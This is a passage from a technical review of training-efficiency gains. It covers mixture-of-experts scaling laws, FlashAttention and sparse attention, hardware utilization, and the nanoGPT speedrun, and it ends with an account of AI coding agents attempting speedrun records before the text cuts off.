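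Krajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, had already let the amount of data vary. They also studied granularity, G, which measures how finely a model divides its experts. Replacing 16 experts with 64 of a quarter the size, and running four of them instead of one, keeps the arithmetic constant but raises the number of possible combinations from 16 to 635,376. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives their law as

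L = c + (g / G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of active parameters. Finer experts shrink the term g / G^γ, but a remains however fine they get. Krajewski and colleagues included it because they assumed that an MoE model is unlikely to beat a dense model with the same total size. In practice, the router's own compute also limits granularity, and in one of their tests G = 8 did better than G = 16.

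Forethought reads a multiplier of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP from Krajewski and colleagues' results and argues that Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2 is too low. A multiplier of 20 is probably too high in general, though. Krajewski and colleagues used the same hyperparameters throughout, whereas Tian and colleagues tuned them for each compute budget and usually found multipliers below 10. Part of the difference also comes from sparsity, since Krajewski's models activated one in 64 experts and Tian's basic design activated one in 32.

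Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models, mostly on budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and fitted the multiplier directly under the name "efficiency leverage". With A for the fraction of experts active and their own definition of granularity, in which experts are half as large at the same G, their fit is approximately

multiplier = (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.076 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²)

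They don't state the bases of the logarithms, but 10 and 2 reproduce their published prediction. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²², the base is 0.047, the exponent is −0.65 and the multiplier is 7.2. The same formula with G = 12 gives these values:

| Experts active | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 | 20 |

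Only the first column lies within the range of the main experiments. To test the prediction at a larger scale, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used 7.1 times as much compute. The MoE model averaged 45.5 on their benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, but did much worse on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (35.7 compared with 48.0). The paper is inconsistent about the final loss. It reports in one place that the MoE model's loss was lower, and in another that it nearly matched the dense model's, with a gap of about 0.01. At a loss near 2, a gap of that size corresponds to roughly 10% of compute, so the multiplier would still be above 6.

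This is the best direct evidence for a multiplier well above 2, but it comes from a single pair of models. The formula also gives a multiplier of about 12 for DeepSeek-V3, close to the ratio of 11.6 with Llama. That agreement deserves little weight, because the formula is being extrapolated by a factor of about 10,000 beyond the main experiments' range, and DeepSeek-V3's other improvements should have made the ratio with Llama larger than the gain from experts alone.

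Theory allows both outcomes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants, not its exponents. Under those conditions, the multiplier would stop growing with compute.

### Does it grow with the number of experts?

More experts help, with diminishing returns. Fedus and colleagues kept operations per token fixed while increasing the number of experts:

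| Experts | Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (T5-Base) | 0.22 billion | 1.636 |
| 16 | 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| 32 | 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
| 64 | 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| 128 | 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| 256 | 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

The first 16 experts lowered the loss by 0.131, while doubling from 128 to 256 lowered it by only 0.005. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the benefit of adding experts likewise dropped sharply beyond 256.

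Newer designs have extended that limit, partly because their experts are smaller. Tian and colleagues' large test model has 384 experts and runs 12 of them plus a shared one. They found that loss kept falling as they lowered the activation ratio to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same trend at sparsity levels from 50% to 98.1%. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Granularity, by contrast, has an optimum. Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss near G = 12, though coarser experts did better when routing was poorly balanced.

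### Memory, communication and inference

The design with the lowest loss per operation may not suit the machines that run it, as the title of *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* suggests. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1,250 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, enough to fill more than 15 chips with 80 gigabytes each. It uses about one eleventh as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B but needs 1.7 times as much memory for its weights. Training also requires memory for the optimizer's running averages, which also grows with the number of stored parameters.

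Each token's vector also has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to return. DeepSeek wrote special software to overlap this traffic with computation. Li and colleagues expected routing to leave chips less busy, so they included a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. Their best two-billion-parameter MoE model was slightly worse than that dense model. Tian and colleagues count only theoretical operations, so their multiplier of 7 is not a wall-clock speedup.

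Routing can also make training less stable. One of Fedus and colleagues' models diverged in 16-bit arithmetic until they ran the router in 32-bit, and they had to start training from smaller random weights.

When a trained model generates text, chips often spend more time reading weights from memory than doing arithmetic. For a single token, DeepSeek-V3 reads only nine experts per layer, one shared by all tokens and eight that the router picks from 256. But a server handles many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts. If the router picked eight experts at random for each of 100 tokens, the batch would use about 96% of the 256, and each expert would process only about three tokens. The server would then read nearly the whole layer from memory to do little work with each expert. Larger batches spread this reading over more tokens, which favors operators with many users and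 chips.

A developer who can't host a large MoE model can train a small dense one to imitate it, but most of the MoE model's gain is lost. When Fedus and colleagues did this with a 3.8-billion-parameter Switch model, the 223-million-parameter copy kept about 30% of the larger model's improvement over T5-Base.

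## Fast attention kernels and cheaper attention

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but move more data between chips and memory. FlashAttention instead runs faster than standard attention by moving much less data, although it does slightly more arithmetic. Because of that extra arithmetic, its compute multiplier is at most 1, but it has cut training time by 13% to 72%, depending on the baseline. Other methods change what attention computes, which can save operations on long texts or make text generation more efficient but sometimes raises the loss.

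### Computing attention in tiles

A GPU has a large, slow memory and small, fast ones next to its arithmetic units. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NVIDIA's A100 chip has 40 to 80 gigabytes of slow memory, which it reads at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of fast memory, and together these deliver about 19 terabytes per second. A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one unit. It reads its inputs from slow memory and writes its results back there.

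Standard attention computes a score for every query-key pair and writes the scores to slow memory. It then reads them back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* puts the score matrix at 16 megabytes for 2,048 tokens and 1 gigabyte per layer for 16,384. At four bytes per score, those sizes are for a single attention head, so a layer with 16 heads needs 16 times as much.

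FlashAttention does the whole calculation in one kernel and never stores the full matrix. For each block of queries, it works as follows:

1. Load the queries and one block of keys and values into fast memory.
2. Compute the scores for this tile, the part of the matrix where the two blocks meet.
3. Update three running quantities for each query, then discard the scores.
4. Repeat with the next block of keys and values.
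5. After the last block, divide to get the final output and write it to slow memory.

The difficulty is the softmax, because each weight depends on the sum over all keys, which is unknown until the last block. The kernel therefore keeps the largest score so far (m), the running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and an unnormalized output (O). When a new block has scores s and values v, and m′ is the new largest score, the updates are

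ℓ ← e^(m − m′) · ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

O ← e^(m − m′) · O + Σ e^(s − m′) · v

Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor e^(m − m′) converts the old totals to the new reference point. Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first block and 3 and 0 in the second, with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40:

| After | m | ℓ | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 1.37 | 17.36 |
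| Block 2 | 3 | 1.55 | 38.38 |

The output is 38.38 / 1.55 ≈ 24.7, the same result an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives, because the method is exact apart from rounding.

Training also needs the attention weights in the backward pass. Standard attention stores them, while FlashAttention recomputes them tile by tile from the queries, the keys and the saved softmax totals.

### More operations, less time

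Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the attention layers of a medium-sized GPT-2, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Slow-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The recomputation adds 13% to the operations, so counting every operation gives attention a compute multiplier of 0.89. The usual count leaves out recomputed operations, so the multiplier is exactly 1. The wall-clock speedup is 5.7x.

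The speedup for a whole training run is smaller and depends on the baseline. Dao and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 in 2.7 days, which was 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's widely used code (9.5 days) and 1.7 times as fast as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM (4.7 days), all to the same perplexity. For BERT, training time fell only from 20.0 minutes, for a record-setting NVIDIA entry in a speed competition, to 17.4 minutes.

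If attention takes a fraction p of each step and becomes s times faster, the whole step becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. With p = 30% and s = 3, attention shrinks from 30% to 10% of the original time, the step takes 80% as long, and the speedup is 1.25. Even if attention took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed 1.43.

In Sanderson and colleagues' nanoGPT experiments, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model (a 1.28x speedup) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.51x). If attention itself became three times faster, it must have taken about a third of the original training time in the smaller model and half in the larger.

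Their compute multipliers for FlashAttention were 1.063 and 1.000. FlashAttention computes the same function as the baseline, so the 6% gain is almost certainly noise. The comparison happens to be a useful check on their other results, because two versions of the same model ended with losses 0.005 apart at the smaller size and 0.010 apart at the larger.

### Successive versions

New chips have repeatedly made the existing kernel inefficient. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, divided the work better among the A100's processors. On the newer H100, however, the same kernel used only 35% of the chip's peak speed, according to Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, who rewrote it for that chip. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, did the same for the B200. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift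 Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, have since improved on that version. The table gives the best speeds for 16-bit arithmetic:

| Kernel | Chip | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | – | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
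| Stashuk and colleagues | B200 | 1,787 | about 79% |

The bottleneck has moved from slow memory to other parts of the chip. The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processors still computes only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that, for a typical tile, the exponentials take as long as the matrix multiplications (1,024 cycles each). Their kernel overlaps the two, approximates some exponentials with polynomials on other arithmetic units, and skips rescaling when the largest score has barely changed. It runs up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library.

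Stashuk and colleagues go further by fixing the reference point m in advance when it is safe, so the running totals never need rescaling. Their kernel is 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4, but only 3.1% faster for causal attention, the kind language models use. The largest relative error in one of the gradients is also about six times as high as FlashAttention-4's.

A faster attention kernel speeds up the whole training step by less than it speeds up attention. FlashAttention-2 is about twice as fast as the original, but it made Dao's 1.3-billion-parameter model train only 4% faster on texts of 2,048 tokens and 29% faster on texts of 8,192. Similarly, speeding up one operation inside the kernel may not speed up the whole kernel. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) moved a 4-bit kernel to a chip with 1.5 times the 4-bit matrix speed, and in one long-text test the kernel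 ran slightly slower than on the previous chip.

Lower precision also makes attention inexact. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) reports an 8-bit kernel that is 1.06 to 1.42 times as fast as the best rival. It also describes an error that could produce a false compute multiplier. Low-precision formats often store one scaling factor for a group of neighboring tokens, so a later token can slightly alter the model's output for an earlier one. A model trained with this leak of information from later tokens had a lower loss when evaluated with the same kernel but did worse under exact attention.

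### Multi-query attention

In ordinary attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Multi-query attention keeps separate queries but shares one set of keys and values among all heads. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reads them again for each new token. With 16 heads, sharing makes this store 16 times smaller. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) introduced the method to reduce memory traffic during generation.

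Sanderson and colleagues cite figures from that paper showing that the time to generate a token in a translation model's decoder fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12-fold speedup. Training time per token hardly changed (13.0 microseconds against 13.2). Translation quality was about the same (28.5 BLEU against 28.4), but perplexity was slightly worse. The training-compute multiplier should therefore be near 1, and it does not measure the main benefit, which is faster generation. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds that sharing keys and values also increases FlashAttention's savings, because there is less data to move.

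Sanderson and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that multi-query attention and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, both improve with scale. From the smaller model to the larger, the multiplier rose from 0.67 to 0.93 for multi-query attention and from 0.52 to 0.96 for sparse attention. The 0.96 is inconsistent with the reported losses, as the comparison with RoPE showed. The 0.93 is too, because multi-query attention also ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 against 3.542), which should give a multiplier above 1. The losses still support some improvement with scale, since both methods did worse than the baseline in the smaller model, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

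Counting steps also leaves out any operations that sparse attention saves within a step. At GPT-2's usual text length of 1,024 tokens, this saving would be small, because comparing tokens and summing their values takes at most about 15% of the larger model's operations.

### Sparse attention and the 4.8–7× estimate

Sparse attention can save far more on long texts. In a text of n tokens, the Sparse Transformer lets each token attend to a number of earlier tokens proportional to √n, so attention's total compute grows as n√n instead of n².

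Approximate attention methods use fewer operations but don't always run faster. In Dao and colleagues' timings, several of them began to overtake exact FlashAttention only at lengths between 512 and 1,024 tokens. On a benchmark of longer inputs, an approximation called Reformer was 1.3 times as fast as standard attention, while FlashAttention was 2.4 times as fast and more accurate. According to ICLR Blogposts, such approximations have seen little use in large language models. A sparse pattern made of whole blocks suits the hardware better because the kernel can skip empty tiles. Dao and colleagues' block-sparse version was two to four times as fast as FlashAttention.

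Sanderson and colleagues' literature estimate for sparse attention is a multiplier of 4.8 to 7. The low end comes from *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), which trained on Wikipedia text in segments of 12,288 bytes. The sparse model took 0.55 time units per iteration and matched the compression of a model with more than twice as many parameters. Sanderson and colleagues give the larger model's time as 1.33 units and calculate

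2 × 1.33 / 0.55 ≈ 4.8

The factor of 2 accounts for the larger model's extra parameters, but those parameters already make its iterations slower, so the calculation counts them twice. If 1.33 is instead the time per iteration for a dense model of the same size, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Either way, the ratio is 1.33 / 0.55 ≈ 2.4, and it measures time per iteration rather than total operations.

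The high end comes from *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), which reports attention running 9 times as fast in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. Sanderson and colleagues take the geometric mean, 7.3, and round it down. Adding up the times is more accurate. By Dao's count, the backward pass does 2.5 times as much work as the forward pass, so the combined speedup is

3.5 / (1/9 + 2.5/6) ≈ 6.6

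The larger problem is that this speedup covers only the attention calculation, at a length of 64,000 tokens. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 entries, causal attention accounts for about 71% of the operations at that length, so making it 6.6 times faster would make a training step about 2.5 times faster. At 4,096 tokens, closer to the length at which DeepSeek did most of V3's pretraining, attention accounts for 13%, and the step would be at most 1.13 times faster. The gain would probably be smaller still, because *Native Sparse Attention* reports smaller speedups on shorter texts.

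The method reduces both operations and time, and it reportedly matches or beats full attention in quality. Its compute multiplier on long texts could therefore be well above 1, but 4.8 to 7 is not a reasonable estimate for ordinary pretraining.

### Utilization in large training runs

Utilization is the number of operations per second that a model's training requires, divided by the chips' peak speed. One argument against crediting kernels and other systems work with large gains is that utilization has barely risen since 2019:

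| Training run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% of the 16-bit peak |

The highest figure is only 1.8 times the lowest. The Llama 3.1 range roughly fits Meta's other published numbers. The run performed 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour, or 342 trillion per second on each GPU, which is 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. That is slightly below the range, perhaps because the GPU-hours include interruptions.

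The other rows are harder to compare. The 2019 figure is for a single chip, so it includes no time spent on communication between chips. Meta trained Llama 4 in an 8-bit format, for which the H100's peak speed is twice as high, so that run reached only about 20% of that peak.

Better kernels may also have kept utilization from falling, so they could have contributed even though it stayed flat. Utilization became harder to maintain as clusters grew, texts got longer, and matrix arithmetic sped up more than memory did. From the A100 to the H100, peak matrix speed rose 3.2-fold, while main-memory bandwidth rose about 1.7-fold, measured against the A100 version with faster memory. Without better kernels, attention would have taken a growing share of each training step.

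Dao measured part of this effect by training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on eight A100s. When the text length rose from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, speed fell from 142 to 72 trillion operations per second without FlashAttention, but rose from 196 to 220 with FlashAttention-2. These figures count all attention operations, although a causal model needs only about half of them. If the unneeded half is excluded, utilization falls from 42% to 19% without FlashAttention, but only from 59% to 57% with FlashAttention-2.

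This is good evidence about the effect of text length but not about large clusters, since eight chips communicate far less than 16,000. It also overstates the effect for the largest models, because attention's share of the operations shrinks as vectors get longer. In Llama 3.1 405B, whose vectors have 16,384 entries, attention takes only about 4% of the operations at 8,192 tokens. If standard attention were 5.7 times slower, as in the GPT-2 measurement, each step would take about 19% longer, and utilization would fall from 41% to about 34%. At 131,072 tokens, the length Meta used late in training, attention's share rises to 40%, and the same slowdown would nearly triple the time per step.

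## The nanoGPT speedrun as a record of small gains

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and October 2026, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds, a speedup of about 400-fold. Every entry has to beat the previous one, so the list of records shows how much each change added to the best recipe available at the time. Most changes added very little. Since the start of 2025, the median record has cut the time by about 1%, and the last two records account for two thirds of the progress.

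### The rules

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues set entrants a target loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, to be reached on eight H100 GPUs. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, using his program llm.c. That run took 45 minutes and is the first entry in the list. Entrants can change almost everything else, including the architecture, but not the streams of training and validation text. They also can't use certain compiler settings that save seconds in the run but add as much as half an hour of preparation. Compilation is untimed, and in October 2025 it took about seven minutes, three times as long as the record run.

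The loss varies between runs, so entrants have to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their mean loss is at most 3.28. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recipe averages 3.279 and that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0015. The average of n runs has a standard error of 0.0015/√n. The 0.001 margin below 3.28 has to be at least 2.33 standard errors, which takes about 13 runs.

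Changes that only make the same calculation run faster are exempt from this test. A later check showed that at least two such records from 2025, and probably four, had an average loss of 3.281. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the modern transformer, a difference of 0.001 at this loss corresponds to about 0.8% of compute. Three of the four records had cut the time by only 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.4%. Keller Jordan, who runs the competition, made a change while retiming an earlier record and thinks it caused the extra loss. Jordan let all four records stand.

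The speedrun format addresses the problem of weak baselines, which inflated many of the speedups announced for new optimizers. It rewards improving the baseline, because anyone who finds better settings for the current recipe can claim a record. A comment in the source of an early version of the *Modded-NanoGPT* page contrasts this with the benchmark in the Sophia paper, where someone who found better AdamW settings would have had no clear way to publish them.

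### From 45 minutes to 68 seconds

The 16 records that followed the baseline in 2024 cut the time from 45 to 3.57 minutes, a factor of 12.6. The median record cut the time by 10%. The largest cut, 32%, came from a record that combined query-key normalization with a new activation function, zero initialization of some layers and padded embeddings. Two others cut about 30% each. One tuned the learning rate and added RoPE, and the other adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast attention kernels. The first record to use the Muon optimizer cut the time by 21%, a speedup of 1.26 times, which is within the range that careful retests of optimizers have found.

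Much of this was catching up to existing practice. According to another comment in the early version, the llm.c baseline was closer to a replication of GPT-2 than to an optimized training program, and many of the techniques in the records were already standard.

Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025. Leaving out the last two, 74 records brought the time from 214.2 to 67.56 seconds. The smallest cut 0.2% and the largest 8.1%, and 69 of the 74 cut less than 4%. The table sorts them, along with the 2024 records, by what appears to be each one's main change:

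| Main change | 2024: records | 2024: combined speedup | 2025–26: records | 2025–26: combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, initialization and training objective | 8 | 3.0× | 27 | 1.67× |
| Kernels, communication and software | 3 | 1.8× | 27 | 1.35× |
| Numerical precision | 1 | 1.05× | 6 | 1.21× |
| Optimizer | 2 | 1.4× | 9 | 1.09× |
| Schedules, batch size and learning rate | 2 | 1.5× | 3 | 1.05× |
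| Data handling | 0 | – | 2 | 1.04× |
| All | 16 | 12.6× | 74 | 3.26× |

The sorting is approximate because many records combine several changes. FlexAttention counts as a kernel here, but it also made it possible to train on 64,000-token sequences instead of 1,024-token ones. Counting it as architecture would raise the 2024 speedup from architecture to 4.3x and lower the speedup from kernels to 1.3x.

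Only some of these gains can count toward a compute multiplier. In the 2025–26 columns, kernel and precision changes, which mostly make the same number of operations run faster, together give a speedup of about 1.6. The other categories give about 2.0. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a record-holder's account of the middle of 2025, has a similar split. It estimates the seconds saved by each component, even when several entered the list together. The machine-learning changes saved about 19 seconds in total, and the engineering changes about 9.

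According to the early version of the *Modded-NanoGPT* page, the record by May 2025 took about 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens for the baseline. Training was 15 times faster but used 13.7 times fewer tokens, so each token was processed only about 1.1 times as fast. Several records had made the kernels much faster, so new components probably slowed each step enough to offset most of that gain.

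### The typical gain and the total

The median cut among the 74 records is 1.1%. If every record had made exactly that cut, the combined speedup would have been only 2.3x. The actual combined speedup is 3.26x, and the five largest cuts account for about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale, where speedups add instead of multiplying.

The time on the list fell by slightly less, a factor of 3.17, because two retimings of the same record raised it from 176 to 180.8 seconds. In February 2025, the organizers began timing ten early steps they had previously left untimed and banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds. A newer version of PyTorch later added another second. Together the retimings added 4.8 seconds, more than most records since then have saved.

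Then two records changed the picture. The first cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.69, with at least six changes at once:

- a cheaper approximation of the softmax over the vocabulary early in training
- 8-bit arithmetic throughout the feed-forward blocks
- a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens
- a new optimizer
- fewer layers and narrower queries and keys in some of them
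- a way of launching the whole training step on the GPU as one unit

The list does not separate their contributions. The second record, Brunborg's own, cut the time to 6.7 seconds, a further speedup of 5.95. Brunborg points out that this is more than the combined speedup of 5.4 from all the earlier records since January 2025.

| Period | Speedup | Share of the logarithmic gain since January 2025 |
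|---|---|---|
| 74 records, including the retimings | 3.17× | 33% |
| 39.9-second record | 1.69× | 15% |
| 6.7-second record | 5.95× | 51% |

A forecast based on the first 74 records would have missed both of these. The last two records account for 39% of the logarithmic gain over the 45-minute baseline, and the 74 small ones account for about 20%.

### N-gram hints

Brunborg uses the ordinary processors (CPUs) in the eight-GPU machine, which were mostly idle during earlier runs, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table records which tokens follow each n-gram, a sequence of n tokens. During training, the program looks up the current n-gram and gives the model the most common next tokens as hints. The model learns how much weight to give them.

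Long n-grams rarely have a match, but when they do, the hint is usually right. Brunborg gives examples from the validation text that occur only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, including passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. The network trains on far less text and has most likely never seen them. Without hints, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, which corresponds to a probability of about 1% to 3% for the right token. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of about 83% to 97%. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

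Because the target is an average loss, low losses on hinted tokens allow higher losses on the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose hints cover 10% of the tokens and bring their loss down to 0.3. The remaining 90% then need to average only 3.61 for the whole text to reach 3.28. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a network that can stop at 3.61 on those tokens needs much less training.

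Brunborg's record continues an earlier trend. In the early 2026 version of the recipe, a table of learned vectors for pairs of tokens cut the time by 5.3%, the third-largest of the 74 gains. The 39.9-second record had a far larger table. All three save time by storing facts about short sequences in a table, so that the network doesn't have to learn them through gradient descent.

This is certainly a wall-clock speedup, since the CPUs come with the machine, but whether it is an algorithmic gain is debatable. The compute multiplier is harder to interpret because counting n-grams takes memory and simple lookups but very little of the arithmetic counted as training compute. The table therefore adds almost nothing to the total. It also draws on about 50 times as many tokens as the 2025 recipe used for training, and nearly four times as many as the baseline, so part of the gain comes from taking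 a little information from much more text.

The rules don't settle the question either. They forbid changing the streams of text, and the network still trains on the same kind of stream, but the hints add information from text outside it. In January 2025, the organizers treated a 2.77-minute run as outside the rules because it used a different tokenizer. That run nearly halved the vocabulary, which would have cut the record by about 7%, and it used no extra text.

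The multiplier for n-gram hints would probably be smaller in a large model. A network with more parameters and data predicts common phrases well without hints, which would remove much of their benefit. Hints could still help with rare passages, because even large models learn little from text they see only once or twice. The n-gram table would also have to stay with the model after training, as the extra experts do in a mixture-of-experts model.

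Even with these doubts, better use of hardware can't explain most of the 400-fold speedup since 2024. The baseline needed about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule, while eight H100s running at their 8-bit peak for 6.7 seconds could perform at most 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The whole series therefore has a compute multiplier of at least 70, though an unknown part of it comes from the table.

### What a single entry measures

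Most ablations compare a change with a plain or outdated recipe. A speedrun entry had to improve a recipe that dozens of people had already tuned, which is a stricter test. For example, Qin and colleagues gave a constrained version of hyper-connections a multiplier of 1.30 in a large mixture-of-experts model, but in the speedrun, a partitioned version cut the time by 0.7%. Four records later, an entrant replaced it with a single saved activation and cut the time by another 0.8%. The speedrun model is shallow and already had other skip connections, so hyper-connections had less to improve.

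Published architectures have done somewhat better. TMTPost (钛媒体, 2026) reported in *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录* that the Chinese company Caiyun set two records, which cut the time by 3.1% and 3.7%, using designs it had presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025. One design gives each layer several kinds of access to the outputs of earlier layers, and the other lets attention heads combine their results differently for each token.

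The size of a gain also depends on when the change enters the recipe. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. In November 2024, an entrant cut training time by 10% by using a separate matrix for each. About a year later, a record that returned to a single matrix and also changed the settings for 8-bit arithmetic cut the time by 2.5%. Two records after that, a set of changes cut another 2.4%, and one of them was to use a single matrix for the first two thirds of training and separate matrices for the rest.

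Some records would not help anyone training a model for another purpose. One cut the record time by 0.4% by ruling out, during validation only, tokens that could not come next in the text. This lowers the measured loss without the model learning anything more. The list also omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often plausible changes fail to help. No description mentions mixture-of-experts, one of the most widely adopted innovations in large models. A method that helps only in larger or longer runs cannot set a record in a competition whose runs now last seconds.

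### Results in larger models

*Modded-NanoGPT* says that some of its methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the output scores. It does report one larger test, in which Jordan scaled the recipe of October 18, 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting model matched the full-size GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the records of that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The cost saving and the speedups measure different things, but they suggest that much of the early gain carried over to a model 12 times as large.

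A second track, which provides a closer comparison, trains a 350-million-parameter model to a target loss of 2.92. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025, a scaled-up version of the small track's recipe reached the target in 29.3 minutes, an 11.9-fold speedup, when the small track's own speedup was 15.0-fold. By April 2025, changes made for the larger model had raised its speedup to 14.2-fold. The two models differ in size by only a factor of three, which makes this a modest test, and both are thousands of times smaller than the largest current models.

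Muon is the clearest case of an idea that began in these competitions and later spread to very large models. Many of its details predate the language speedrun and came from a contest to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Those experiments led Jordan and colleagues to use a fifth-degree polynomial in the Newton–Schulz iteration, with coefficients chosen for speed rather than exact convergence. Query-key normalization, RoPE and multi-token prediction also appear in both the speedrun and large models, but entrants took these from existing research.

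Karpathy's nanochat has a similar leaderboard with a more demanding target. Entrants must match the full-size GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks, which took about three hours on eight H100s in early 2026. Because the target is a benchmark score, a trick that improves only the validation loss would not help. Another offshoot fixes the amount of training text and allows unlimited compute. Its entries have used ensembles of many models, which would be far too slow for the speedrun.

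### The step-count track and AI agents

In the speedrun's third track, the model architecture and data are fixed, and entrants can change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and related hyperparameters. They aim to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible, however long each step takes. This isolates the optimizer's effect better than the main competition does. But counting steps can overstate the compute saved, since methods such as SOAP need more arithmetic per step than Muon, the track's reference optimizer.

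The track has become a test of whether AI agents can do research. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the program behind each of 19 records and tested whether they could reproduce the next improvement. They struggled even with detailed hints. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a harder task from May 2026, in which two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), tried to set new records. Over two weeks, they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, while the best human entry needed 2,990.

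The agents got their results by combining and tuning ideas that people had already published. When Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff also intervened about 100 times, and Claude Code repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions.

The agents also made the familiar mistake of not always retuning the learning rate before adjusting a new optimizer's other settings, so they may have rejected good methods too early. Prime Intellect cites Shampoo and SOAP in the first round as an example. Both agents' best recipes in the final round used SOAP for some of the weight matrices. The agents were reluctant to remove anything, too. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code test its final recipe with each component left out in turn, dropping the parts that made the result worse saved about 20 steps.

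By August 2026, people had reduced the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, with 153 autonomous runs by 18 models and eight H200 GPUs for each run. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, so closing the whole gap to the human record would have meant saving 690. These are some of the best results for individual models:

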